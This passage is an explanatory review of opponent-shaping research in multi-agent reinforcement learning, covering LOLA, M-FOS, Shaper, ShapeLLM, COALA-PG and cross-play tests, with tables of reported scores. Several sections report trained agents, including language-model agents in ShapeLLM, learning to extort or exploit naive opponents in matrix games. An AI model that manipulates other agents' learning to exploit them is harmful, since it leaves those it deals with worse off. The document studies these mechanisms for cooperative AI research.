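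SOS can't use the responder's threat. Hutter explains that because each player here has only one parameter, the safeguard in SOS forces its update to have the same sign as LookAhead's, which always moves the responder towards accepting.

### What if the assumed rate is wrong?

Hutter tested a mismatch between the assumed and actual learning rates in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, using the same kind of agents and range of rates as in chicken. Every agent's actual rate was 1, and both members of a pair assumed the same rate, between 0.1 and 100.

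Cooperation survives a large overestimate of the opponent's learning rate better than a large underestimate. LOLA agents that assumed a low rate learned to defect. Mutual cooperation was almost certain when they assumed a rate of about 3, three times the true rate. At higher assumed rates, cooperation was less reliable but still the most likely outcome. Results were similar for SOS pairs, mixed pairs and a repeated version of the game.

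Assuming the opponent's true learning rate doesn't work best here, partly because the opponent isn't the naive learner that LOLA assumes. Hutter compares a high assumed rate to looking several of the opponent's steps ahead. If that comparison holds, the decline at the highest assumed rates agrees with the finding of Meulemans and colleagues that LOLA agents earn little reward when they look many steps ahead. But the causes may differ, because one very long step isn't the same as many short ones.

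Two agents may also assume different learning rates. The table gives the row agent's average payoff against the column agent. Mutual cooperation is worth 30 and mutual defection 10.

| Assumed rate | Against 1 | Against 3 | Against 10 | Against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 29.5 | 29.7 |
| 3 | 29.4 | 29.8 | 29.1 | 29.6 |
| 10 | 29.4 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 27.6 |
| 30 | 29.1 | 29.6 | 28.0 | 23.9 |

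Most of these differences are within the error margins of about 0.4 to 1.6 points. The clear exception is the pair in which both agents assumed a rate of 30. Agents gained no advantage by raising their own assumed rate, so there is little reason to choose a rate above 3 for this game. In chicken, by contrast, unequal rates let one agent exploit the other.

With all learning rates at 1, payoffs were high on average but still fluctuated noticeably after 200 updates. Hutter concludes that the agents were still trying to take advantage of each other. A single score at the end of training might not show these fluctuations.

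These experiments vary what agents assume about their opponents, but not how fast the opponents really learn. The Hamiltonian game shows why the actual rate could matter. Let player 1 use LOLA with a small step δ and let player 2 learn naively at rate δ₂. The pair then approaches the equilibrium only if

δ₂ < 2η

If player 2 learns more than twice as fast as player 1 assumes, the players spiral outwards. Under the original two-term rule, the limit is lower (δ₂ < η), so any underestimate makes them spiral outwards. Overestimating player 2's learning rate doesn't harm stability here as long as δ is small enough, but in the tandem game a higher η makes the outcome worse for two LOLA players.

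### Shaping without a look-ahead rate

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* lists the need to know the opponent's learning rule among LOLA's significant limitations, and the learning rate is part of that rule. One response is to stop simulating the opponent's learning step, as LOQA does according to *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). LOQA assumes that the opponent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the opponent's expected return from that action. Since Q depends on the shaping agent's policy, the agent can calculate how changing its behaviour would alter the opponent's choices.

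This calculation doesn't use a look-ahead rate, so there is no rate to misestimate. However, the formula still includes an assumption about how strongly the opponent responds to payoffs, and the assumed strength depends on the scale of the payoffs. If one action is worth 1 point more than another, the assumed opponent chooses it 73% of the time. Multiplying all payoffs by 3 leaves the dilemma unchanged but raises that figure to 95%.

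## What happens against other kinds of opponent?

LOLA models its opponent as a naive learner, but most of the results so far come from pairs of agents that used the same method. Against a different kind of learner, a shaping agent may exploit its opponent or be exploited by it.

### LOLA's own tests

Foerster and colleagues ran a round-robin tournament in which each algorithm played every other for 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA's opponents were older methods, with settings taken from the literature. Two were Q-learners, which estimate the return from each action and usually take the best one. One estimated returns for its own actions alone, and the other for combinations of both players' actions. Policy hill-climbing also estimates returns, but it shifts its probabilities towards the best action in small steps. WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast") changes its learning rate depending on whether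 it is winning or losing.

LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that it had shaped the other algorithms' learning. That is plausible, but they published only each algorithm's average over all its opponents. LOLA could have earned a high average by cooperating with some opponents or by defecting against opponents that kept cooperating. The average also depends on which opponents took part.

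A smaller experiment is more informative because it gives both players' scores. It paired naive learners, LOLA agents and second-order LOLA agents, which assume that their opponent uses LOLA. With these payoffs, we can work out from the scores how often each player cooperated. If players 1 and 2 score s₁ and s₂ per round, player 1 cooperated in a fraction

2 + (s₁ + 2s₂)/3

of rounds, and swapping s₁ and s₂ gives the fraction for player 2. The last column below uses this formula. The figures are averages, so they may combine runs that ended in cooperation with runs that ended in defection.

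| Pair | Scores | Rounds in which each cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99, −1.99 | 1%, 1% |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28, −1.54 | 55%, 63% |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04, −1.04 | 96%, 96% |
| LOLA and second-order LOLA | −1.14, −1.17 | 84%, 85% |
| Naive and second-order LOLA | −1.46, −1.46 | 54%, 54% |

LOLA scored slightly more than its naive opponent but didn't exploit it. LOLA would have done better under mutual cooperation, and the naive learner did better than it would have against another naive learner.

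Against an opponent that uses LOLA, a player gets −1.54 with naive learning, −1.17 with second-order LOLA and −1.04 with LOLA. LOLA is therefore the best reply to itself among these three rules, even though only second-order LOLA models the opponent correctly. Foerster and colleagues suggest on this basis that LOLA against LOLA is stable among local, gradient-based learning rules.

The evidence for that claim is thin, because it comes from only two alternatives, both close relatives of LOLA, and a single step size of 0.5. Foerster and colleagues don't claim to have proved it, and they note that an adversary might take advantage of LOLA by searching globally instead of following gradients. A rule is stable only if no alternative does better against it, so one successful adversary would refute the broader claim that LOLA can't be exploited.

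### M-FOS finds a way to exploit LOLA

Five years later, Lu and colleagues found such an adversary. They trained M-FOS separately against each opponent in the prisoner's dilemma, with 100 learning steps in each of the opponent's runs. M-FOS didn't require the opponent's learning rule or payoffs, but it received both players' exact five-probability policies from the previous step, which is much more information than a player could get from a few moves.

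The table lists both players' scores for each pair, in the order the players are named. M-MAML is a baseline that learns a good starting policy and then updates it as a naive learner would.

| Pair | Scores |
|---|---|
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51, −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73, −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-MAML | −0.67, −1.86 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 each |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30, −1.52 |
| LOLA and M-MAML | −1.04, −1.15 |
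| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 each |
| M-MAML and naive | −1.25, −1.28 |
| M-MAML and M-MAML | −1.17 each |
| Naive and naive | −1.98 each |

The scores for LOLA against a naive learner, −1.30 and −1.52, are close to those from 2017, but the suggestion that LOLA is hard to exploit has not held up. A player facing LOLA gets −0.73 with M-FOS, compared with −1.09 with LOLA. Against M-FOS, the LOLA agent gets −2.09, slightly less than it could guarantee itself by always defecting. By the formula above, LOLA cooperated in about 82% of those rounds and M-FOS in about 36%.

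LOLA is vulnerable here because M-FOS doesn't take the naive learning step that LOLA predicts, so LOLA's attempts to influence that step are misdirected.

The result depends on how Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS. They tried two optimisers and reported the better result for each pairing. One was PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. The other was a genetic algorithm, which generates random variants of the best policy found so far and keeps whichever scores highest. Their appendix gives both sets of results:

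| M-FOS trained with | Scores against a naive learner | Scores against LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | −0.51, −2.14 | −1.03, −1.02 |
| Genetic algorithm | −0.745, −1.69 | −0.73, −2.09 |

When M-FOS was trained with PPO, it and LOLA cooperated almost all the time. M-FOS learned to exploit LOLA only when trained with the genetic algorithm, the kind of global search that Foerster and colleagues had not tested. This result therefore doesn't contradict their narrower suggestion that LOLA is stable among gradient-based rules, but a player choosing a learning rule has no reason to consider only gradient-based ones.

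The genetic algorithm also needed to play through many complete LOLA learning runs. The experiment proves that a profitable reply to LOLA exists, but an opponent that meets LOLA only once may not find it.

### How extortion works

M-FOS used different strategies against different opponents. Against the naive learner, it played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative enough. It then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection, changing policy each time the learner started to adapt.

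Because this only works on a slow learner, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against an opponent that sees M-FOS's next policy and takes 1,000 gradient steps to find its best reply before playing. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, using a strategy close to zero-determinant extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. *AI Finds A Way* lists this as an unexpected rediscovery by a learning algorithm.

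As before, let the extortionist cooperate with probability a after cooperation and never after defection, and suppose the opponent cooperates in a fraction q of rounds. Over a long match, the extortionist then cooperates in a fraction aq. Compared with mutual defection, which pays −2, the two players gain

extortionist: (2 − a)q

opponent: (2a − 1)q

The opponent controls only q, which multiplies both gains, so it can't change the ratio between them with any strategy. With a = 0.7, the extortionist gains 1.3 for every 0.4 that the opponent gains. The opponent still does best by cooperating in every round, as long as a is above 1/2. If the best-replying opponent in M-FOS's test always cooperated, M-FOS's score of −0.71 implies that M-FOS cooperated in 71% of rounds and its opponent scored about −1.58.

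As a falls towards 1/2, the opponent's gain shrinks to zero and the extortionist's score approaches −0.5. No strategy can score above −0.5 against an opponent that gets at least −2, and any opponent can guarantee itself −2 by always defecting. A shaper that scores above −0.5 must therefore be facing an opponent that scores less than it could by always defecting. Both the naive learner and LOLA did this against M-FOS, where they scored below −2.

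According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, some human players defect against an extortionist even though this hurts both sides, which may push the extortionist towards fairer terms. The learning algorithms that M-FOS exploited never did this because they were updated to increase their own short-term reward, and under extortion, cooperating gives the highest short-term reward.

### Opponents that look for the best reply

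A learning opponent can also exploit a shaper. Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) argue in *Best Response Shaping* that LOLA and POLA are vulnerable to this because they look only a few of the opponent's learning steps ahead. An opponent that optimises for longer may find weaknesses that this short lookahead misses.

To test this, they pitted trained POLA agents in the coin game against a tree search, which simulates possible continuations of the game and picks the most profitable move. The search earned more than it would have through full cooperation. POLA agents had earlier defended themselves well against a scripted defector in the prisoner's dilemma, but always defecting is only one of many ways to exploit an agent.

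Their own method trains an agent against a neural network that approximates the best reply to whatever the agent does. They note that such training can teach the agent to rely on its opponent tolerating some defection, as extortion does. Two agents that both rely on this may fail to cooperate with each other, so they added a second objective, in which the agent plays a copy of itself. They proved that in symmetric games this is equivalent to sharing the reward.

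Aghajohari and colleagues report that the tree search cooperated fully with the resulting agents. This rules out the weakness they found in POLA, but it doesn't by itself rule out extortion, because full cooperation is also the best reply to an extortionist. Checking for extortion with this kind of test requires both players' scores.

### Matching pennies and chicken

M-FOS also beat every other method in matching pennies, with average scores of 0.20 against naive learners, 0.19 against LOLA and 0.22 against M-MAML. LOLA scored only 0.02 against naive learners because it gradually moved towards playing heads and tails equally often, where it could neither lose nor win on average. M-FOS kept the naive learner moving in a cycle and stayed one step ahead of it. An opponent that stayed at 50/50 would have lost nothing on average, so M-FOS must have kept LOLA away from that equilibrium too.

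In chicken, LOLA beat M-FOS, scoring 0.87 to M-FOS's −0.94. The game used the same payoffs as Willi and colleagues, with −100 each for a crash. Lu and colleagues explain that, from most random starts, LOLA goes straight with high probability after a single update. M-FOS also started from a random policy, and by the time it could respond, swerving was its best option.

When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS learn its starting policy, the result reversed, with M-FOS scoring 0.5 and LOLA −1.5. In this game, the agent that commits first has the advantage. The same tendency to commit hurts two LOLA agents when they play each other. They averaged −85.96 each, which means they crashed in about 86% of rounds.

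### Shaper and the value of memory

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* introduced Shaper, a simpler version of M-FOS. M-FOS uses one network to play and another to decide how to shape, whereas Shaper uses a single network with a memory that lasts through the opponent's whole learning run. This memory holds what has happened in the current episode ("history"), which an agent needs for strategies such as tit-for-tat. It also holds what happened in earlier episodes ("context"), which shows how the opponent's policy is changing.

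In these experiments, agents played finite games and learned from samples, whereas in the earlier matrix-game experiments they calculated exact returns. The results cover 20 randomly initialised opponents, all naive learners trained with PPO. The comparison included the Good Shepherd, a shaper that remembers at most the previous round and keeps one fixed policy throughout the opponent's learning run.

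| Shaper | Prisoner's dilemma: shaper, opponent | Rounds in which each cooperated | Matching pennies: shaper, opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 10%, 100% | 0.9, −0.9 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 27%, 83% | 0.8, −0.8 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 80%, 90% | 0.0, 0.0 |
| None (two naive learners) | −2.0, −2.0 | 0%, 0% | 0.0, 0.0 |

The cooperation rates come from the same formula as before and are approximate, because the paper rounds these scores to one decimal place. Shaper's opponent cooperated in almost every round, while Shaper defected in about nine rounds out of ten. The paper calls the policies of all three shapers "extortion-like", but Shaper's score is well above the −0.5 limit for extortion. Shaper's opponent would have gained 0.8 points per round by defecting.

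Meulemans and colleagues summarise earlier work as finding that one learning-aware agent among naive learners often improves the outcome for everyone. LOLA and the Good Shepherd did so in the prisoner's dilemma, where their naive opponents scored about −1.5 and −1.3 respectively, compared with −2 under mutual defection. But M-FOS in this experiment and Shaper left their opponents worse off than mutual defection would have.

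The Good Shepherd's shaper scores zero in matching pennies because its policy is fixed. An opponent can learn to exploit any fixed policy that favours heads or tails, so the safest one is 50/50, which wins nothing on average. To do better, a shaper has to adapt its play to what the opponent is currently doing.

How much memory this takes depends on episode length. Shaper scored 0.5 in matching pennies with two-round episodes, but 0.0 when the experimenters erased its memory between episodes. With 100-round episodes it scored 0.5 either way, because it could work out the opponent's current policy within one episode.

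#### When the opponent stops learning

Another test checked whether a shaper adapts when its opponent stops learning. The opponent learned for two episodes of the prisoner's dilemma and then kept its policy fixed. While an opponent is learning, a shaper may gain by rewarding its cooperation, because the reward makes the opponent's next update more cooperative. After learning stops, the shaper should play the best reply to the fixed policy, such as always defecting against an opponent that cooperates unconditionally.

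An agent that remembers only the previous round can't make this change, because its input is the same whether or not the opponent is still learning. In the experiment, the Good Shepherd kept its old strategy. Shaper averaged −0.8 and its opponent −2.0, while a version of Shaper without memory of earlier episodes averaged −1.25 and its opponent −1.75.

The paper describes Shaper as switching to defection against both cooperative and uncooperative opponents. The scores only partly fit that description, since they imply that Shaper still cooperated in about 40% of rounds, almost exactly as often as the version without memory. But Shaper's opponents cooperated in about 80% of rounds, compared with about 58% for the other version's opponents. Shaper may have influenced its opponents more before they stopped learning, or it may have fitted its moves better to their final policies. The published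 averages don't show which explanation is right, so the test is good evidence that memory helps but weaker evidence about how.

### Language models as shapers and opponents

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* adapts this approach to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and each chose a move by producing a single letter. The opponent's prompt contained the rules and the last round's moves. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of every outcome so far, which carried over across the opponent's updates. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The opponent learned after each episode, and the shaper learned only after the whole trial.

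The experiments covered four standard games and one altered prisoner's dilemma, in which the shaper alone received 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation. After training, each pair played 100 games.

| Game | Shaper's highest possible payoff | Shaper | Opponent | Average for two naive learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Matching pennies | 1 | 0.99 | −0.99 | About 0 |
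| Chicken | 3 | 2.98 | 1.01 | 2.00 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 1.30 |
| Altered prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 5.88 | 2.86 | 1.00 |

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The shaper's 3.96 is again too high for extortion, which can earn at most about 3.67 with these payoffs. The two scores imply that the shaper cooperated in about 3% of rounds and its opponent in nearly all of them. The opponent could have earned at least 1 per round by defecting, but by the end it hardly ever defected, so it had almost no experience to learn this from.

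During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it to almost nothing.

#### Does the opponent's starting policy matter?

A language model's first moves depend on which letters stand for the actions. The experimenters used this to create opponents that began by cooperating, playing heads or swerving with a probability of about 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. The table gives the scores of the shaper and its opponent.

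| Starting probability | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.75 | 3.99, 0.01 | 0.96, −0.96 | 3.00, 1.00 |
| About 0.50 | 3.95, 0.04 | 0.99, −0.99 | 2.99, 1.01 |
| About 0.25 | 3.98, 0.07 | 0.99, −0.99 | 2.95, 1.05 |

The shaper came close to its maximum in every case. The paper also reports that opponents did worse in the prisoner's dilemma if they started out more cooperative, but those differences are within the margins of error.

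Two details limit what these results show about robustness. First, the starting probabilities are loose averages. In the prisoner's dilemma, the "0.25" opponent cooperated with a probability from 0.12 to 0.75, depending on the previous round. Second, the experimenters trained a new shaper for each opponent, and in the prisoner's dilemma they also changed the training settings each time. The results therefore show that the training procedure works against varied opponents, but not whether one trained shaper could handle all of them.

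A control experiment in chicken gives better evidence that the shaper does shape its opponent. Two naive learners always settled into a pattern where one swerved and the other went straight. To test whether extra information was enough to win, the experimenters gave one of them a count of the outcomes so far in the current episode. That learner averaged 2.60 against an opponent with one pair of letters but only 1.00 against an opponent with another pair, so the starting policies decided the result. The shaper scored 2.99 against an opponent with the second pair.

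When the experimenters listed the actions in the opposite order in the prompt, both players began by cooperating in about 99% of rounds. In some runs of the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, they barely explored other actions. The experimenters treated this as a training problem and added a bonus for exploration. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper then became more effective, but it replaced the existing cooperation with exploitation, scoring 3.99 to its opponent's 0.02.

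### The shaper's own payoffs decide the outcome

In all five games, ShapeLLM's shaper steered its opponent towards the outcome that gave the shaper the highest reward. That outcome was mutual cooperation in stag hunt and the altered prisoner's dilemma, but in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma it was the shaper defecting while its opponent cooperated. The opponent cooperated about as readily in both versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and only the shaper's reward for cooperating in return had changed.

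M-FOS's behaviour also depended on its reward. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that when M-FOS maximised the average of both players' payoffs, it led every opponent tested into constant mutual cooperation. When it maximised only its own payoff, it exploited the weaker learners.

Doing well against a naive learner doesn't show that an agent cooperates, and in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma a very high score is evidence that it doesn't. Two players who always cooperate get −1 each per round on LOLA's scale, so an agent can average more than −1 only by defecting while its opponent cooperates.

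## Do independently trained agents cooperate with each other?

Most of the results so far don't cover agents that are trained separately and meet only afterwards, as might happen if two companies each trained an agent to act for them. Self-play agents share a learning rule and its settings, and they have usually adjusted to each other throughout a training run. Most of the shapers that faced other methods had also trained against the kind of opponent they later played.

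### What self-play leaves out

Agents trained together can settle on a convention that agents from other pairs may not have learned. Suppose two agents get 1 point each if they drive on the same side of the road and 0 if they don't. If half the pairs learn to keep left and half learn to keep right, every agent scores 1 with its training partner, but agents from different pairs average 0.5.

Cross-play reveals this kind of failure and needs no extra training if the researcher has already run several random seeds, but it is still uncommon. For example, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* used five seeds, yet in its final evaluation each agent plays the partner it trained with.

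The prisoner's dilemma is an easy cross-play test because it has only one cooperative outcome. Two separately trained agents will cooperate throughout if both start by cooperating and then reciprocate. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) paired LOLA agents from separate runs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that all the pairs cooperated. They argue that cooperation is harder in bargaining problems, where several outcomes benefit both players but the players disagree about which is best.

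### A game with more than one fair outcome

Their simplest example is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers:

| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Always choosing Bach gives the largest total payoff, and always choosing Stravinsky gives equal payoffs. Alternating gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises their product. Each outcome has a reasonable principle behind it. Nobody gains from a mismatch, so the temptation to defect can't explain a failure to cooperate here.

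Stastny and colleagues tested two methods, LOLA and approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich introduced amTFT, which reciprocates but doesn't try to shape its partner's learning. It learns one policy for cooperating and another for punishing, and starts punishing when the partner departs from the cooperative policy. The user decides what the cooperative policy should maximise. One version maximised the total payoff, and the other the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality.

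An earlier draft of the study, by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, gives the average payoffs per round over 40 training runs of each method:

| Pair | Partners from the same run | Partners from different runs |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 2.69, 1.34 | 1.30, 0.70 |
| amTFT, both maximising the total | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| amTFT, both penalising inequality | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
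| amTFT, one of each | – | 0.00, 0.00 |

LOLA agents' average payoffs roughly halve when they play with independently trained partners instead of the ones they trained with. Agents score only when their choices match, so these averages imply that they matched in about 90% of rounds with their training partners but only 45% with independently trained ones. Without any cooperation, player 1 can guarantee an average of 1.33 by choosing Bach at random a third of the time, and player 2 can guarantee 0.67 by choosing it two thirds of the time. The LOLA agents therefore got about as much with independently trained partners as each could have guaranteed without cooperation.

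LOLA has no setting for fairness, so different runs reach different outcomes by chance. Most pairs of agents trained in the same run ended close to one of the three outcomes described above. Stastny and colleagues (2021) sorted the trained policies by outcome. Cross-play scores fell slightly when both agents came from pairs with the same outcome, and sharply when the outcomes differed.

Each method's settings were also chosen based on its results in self-play, so the agents weren't tuned to play with independently trained partners. Better tuning might reduce the mild losses between agents with the same norm, but two developers could still aim for different outcomes.

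### How two reciprocal agents punish each other

Suppose player 1 thinks the outcome with the largest total payoff is fair, and player 2 thinks equal payoffs are fair. Each player does its part in the outcome it thinks is fair and punishes the other for not doing theirs.

In the first round, player 1 chooses Bach, player 2 chooses Stravinsky, and both get 0. Each concludes that the other has refused to cooperate. The harshest punishment player 1 can inflict by repeating one action is to keep choosing Bach, which limits player 2 to 1 point per round. Player 2 can limit player 1 to 2 points per round by always choosing Stravinsky. Both therefore repeat their first choice and get 0 in every round, even though both would have done better under either idea of fairness.

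LOLA agents may fail in this way, because a policy that punishes departures from one outcome will also punish a partner that learned a different one. amTFT's zeros have a simpler cause, which is that it doesn't classify a different norm as defection in this game, so its agents keep choosing different concerts.

Agents did punish their partners in a grid game by Stastny and colleagues, a bargaining version of the coin game. The two players can collect one kind of coin only by stepping on it together, and it is worth more to one of them. Another kind is available to only one player. If the goal is to reduce inequality, the disadvantaged player should take some of these individual coins as compensation. An agent that instead maximises the total payoff treats some of those moves as defection and punishes them.

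The table shows amTFT's cross-play scores in that game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two norms. "Either" is a modified agent that accepts both norms.

| First player's norm | Second player: total | Second player: equality | Second player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
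| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Different norms caused a collapse in one arrangement (0.12) but not in the other (0.92), probably because each agent in the second arrangement held the norm that favoured its partner, so neither demanded anything the other refused.

The LOLA results from this game are weaker evidence. Nearly all runs reached similar, fairly equal outcomes, so the researchers had to sort them into two norms by small differences. They also discarded runs in which neither agent learned to collect coins.

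#### Flexibility has a price

Before punishing its partner, the modified agent checks whether the partner is following another norm on the agent's list. If so, the agent picks again at random from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the listed norms. In the worst case above, the score rises from 0.12 to 0.69 if the second player is flexible and to 0.91 if the first player is.

A flexible agent that meets an insistent one ends up following the insistent agent's norm. This gives each developer a reason to deploy an insistent agent, but if both do, cooperation fails.

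Stastny and colleagues show that no training method can remove this trade-off completely. In Bach or Stravinsky, if player 2's policy supports the Stravinsky outcome as an equilibrium, player 1 can't get more than 2 per round against it, since otherwise player 1 would have a reason to deviate from that equilibrium. By the same argument, player 2 can't get more than 1 against a policy that supports the Bach outcome. When these two policies meet, player 1 can therefore earn at most 2 and player 2 at most 1, and the example shows that they can earn much less. A policy that lets a partner favoring a different outcome earn more than this limit can be exploited.

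### Shapers that meet other shapers

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* also reports a cross-play test, which paired trained Shaper, M-FOS and Good Shepherd (GS) agents with each other. The agents had trained against naive learners in a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma. None of the agents updated its weights during the test, but Shaper and M-FOS could still adapt through memory. The table gives the row player's average score over five seeds.

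| | Against Shaper | Against GS | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 16.48 | 28.61 | 7.32 |
| GS | 20.23 | 0 | 1.91 |
| M-FOS | 5.08 | 1.35 | 16.25 |

Shaper and M-FOS agents both do well when paired with an agent of the same type, but badly when paired with each other. A Shaper agent and an M-FOS agent score 12.40 in total, compared with about 33 for two Shaper agents or two M-FOS agents. That is barely better than two naive learners, which use no shaping and score 11.12 in total (5.56 each) when trained together in this game.

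An agent can also do worse with a partner trained by the same method than with one trained by a different method. Two GS agents score exactly 0, probably because they never complete an interaction that gives a reward, while GS paired with Shaper has the highest combined score in the table. The score of 0 could not have been predicted from GS's result against naive learners, where it scored 16.16.

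The table partly supports the paper's conclusion that Shaper learns more robust policies, because GS and M-FOS each do better with Shaper than with each other. But M-FOS earns less than a third as much with Shaper as with another M-FOS agent. The table covers only three methods and one game, so it is better evidence that cross-play results are hard to predict than that any one method is robust.

### Learning among naive partners

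Another approach is to vary an agent's partners during training. Meulemans and colleagues think two pressures make LOLA cooperate, one from shaping a naive learner and one from meeting another extortionist. Their design creates both pressures by training agents in a mixed group of real partners, instead of with a simulated partner as in LOLA. Some partners are naive, and others are learning-aware, meaning that they can observe and shape how others learn.

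They first tested this in the prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients. Agents trained against naive learners learned to extort them, and two of these agents became cooperative when they then trained against each other. This helps explain why M-FOS cooperated in self-play, since Lu and colleagues had gradually replaced its naive opponents with copies of itself.

Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate, but groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. With only learning-aware agents, no agent could watch a partner learn during a match, so none could learn from experience that rewarding cooperation would produce more of it later. In a mixed group, even an agent that has so far always defected gets a higher return by rewarding a naive partner's cooperation. Agents that started with a 1% chance of cooperating still learned to cooperate in mixed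 groups.

#### Weighing present rewards against future ones

For games without exact gradients, Meulemans and colleagues developed a model-free method called COALA-PG. A naive learner usually plays a batch of B games in parallel and learns from all of them at once, so one action by the shaper has only about 1/B of the influence on the learner's next update. COALA-PG therefore judges each action by

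(1/B) × reward in the rest of the current episode + average reward in all later episodes

where the average is over the batch. The M-FOS rule, as they reconstructed it from its published code, omits the factor 1/B. With B = 16, it gives the current episode 16 times as much weight as COALA-PG does, which drowns out the benefits of shaping.

In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, four learning-aware agents met naive learners 75% of the time and each other the rest. No agent knew which kind of partner it had. Agents trained with COALA-PG extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other. With the M-FOS rule, the whole group defected. This shows that mixing partners isn't enough to produce cooperation if the learning rule weighs the future badly. It doesn't contradict the earlier M-FOS results, which came from exact returns and policies defined by five probabilities.

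They also trained COALA-PG and M-FOS agents together, still alongside naive learners. COALA-PG averaged a reward of 0.850 and M-FOS 0.853, on a scale where mutual defection gives 0 and mutual cooperation gives 1. So two different learning rules can cooperate on equal terms, at least when they train together. They didn't try COALA-PG against LOLA, because they expected COALA-PG to see many complete LOLA learning runs and extort LOLA as it would any naive learner.

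#### Cleaning a shared river

The larger environment, CleanUp-lite, is a two-player grid game with an orchard and a river. Each apple is worth 1 point. Dirt keeps appearing in the river, and apples grow more slowly as it builds up and stop growing at three patches. Cleaning earns nothing directly, so each player is better off if the other does it. A player can also zap the other, which usually freezes it for five steps.

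Agents trained only against naive learners got those learners to do more of the cleaning and to zap less. The agents were exploiting the naive learners, but the learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods.

In the mixed group, again with 75% naive partners, COALA-PG agents earned more with each other than agents trained by the other methods did. They also divided the cleaning more evenly and zapped less. The naive learners started as copies of the learning-aware agents, because learning the game from scratch would have taken too long. These results from five seeds are good evidence that the mechanism works when cooperation requires many coordinated steps.

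These results aren't evidence about how agents play with partners they didn't train with, though. The learning-aware agents drew their partners from the group they trained in, so a group could develop its own convention for sharing the work, just as a self-play pair can.

### Partners that adapt within a single game

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) produced cooperation without separate naive learners. Their agents are recurrent networks that take the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma as input. These networks can learn in context, meaning they can change their behaviour during a game while their weights stay fixed.

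Each agent played half of its training games against another learning agent and half against a "tabular" agent, a fixed memory-one policy with five random probabilities. It didn't know which kind of partner it had. Defection is usually the best reply to a random policy, but if the tabular agents responded only to the other player's last move, cooperating would be the better reply to about one in eight of them. An agent therefore gains by working out what its partner is like and adapting.

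Weis and colleagues trained agents with either A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, or a method they call Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which trains a network to predict how games continue and favours actions with better predicted results. Pairs of learning agents came to cooperate under both methods, across ten seeds.

Both methods ended in mutual defection instead of cooperation when there were no tabular agents in the mix, and also when the tabular agents stayed but each agent knew from the start of a game who its partner was. An agent with that information doesn't need to work out its partner's strategy from the game, so it has less reason to become adaptable. The A2C test without tabular agents is cleaner than the PPI one, which also replaced the games PPI had studied before training. The tests only compared a half-and-half mix with no tabular agents, so they don't show how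 small a share of tabular agents would be enough to produce cooperation.

#### From adapting to cooperating

To test the mechanism, they separated it into three stages:

1. They trained agents only against tabular policies. These agents learned to identify a policy and switch to the best reply during the game.
2. They froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, because the frozen agent adapted to pressure just as a naive learner does, only much faster.
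3. They trained two extortionists against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more during the game, and the weight updates then reinforced that change.

This sequence closely matches the explanation by Meulemans and colleagues, with adaptation during a game taking the place of a naive learner's updates.

The third stage was less reliable with A2C. The extortionists moved towards cooperation at first, but with some seeds they later returned to mutual defection. The A2C extortionists had also learned a harsher strategy in the second stage, scoring about 1.25 per round against the frozen agent, compared with about 0.9 for PPI. Mutual cooperation gives a reward of 1 per round.

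Neither study of mixed groups paired agents from separately trained groups. In the prisoner's dilemma, such agents would probably cooperate, as separately trained LOLA agents did. Bach or Stravinsky would be a harder test, because one group could settle on Bach and another on Stravinsky. Practice with varied partners might teach an agent to recognise the other group's norm and follow it, but an insistent partner can exploit an agent that readily gives way.

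## What is the coin game, and what results were reported on it?

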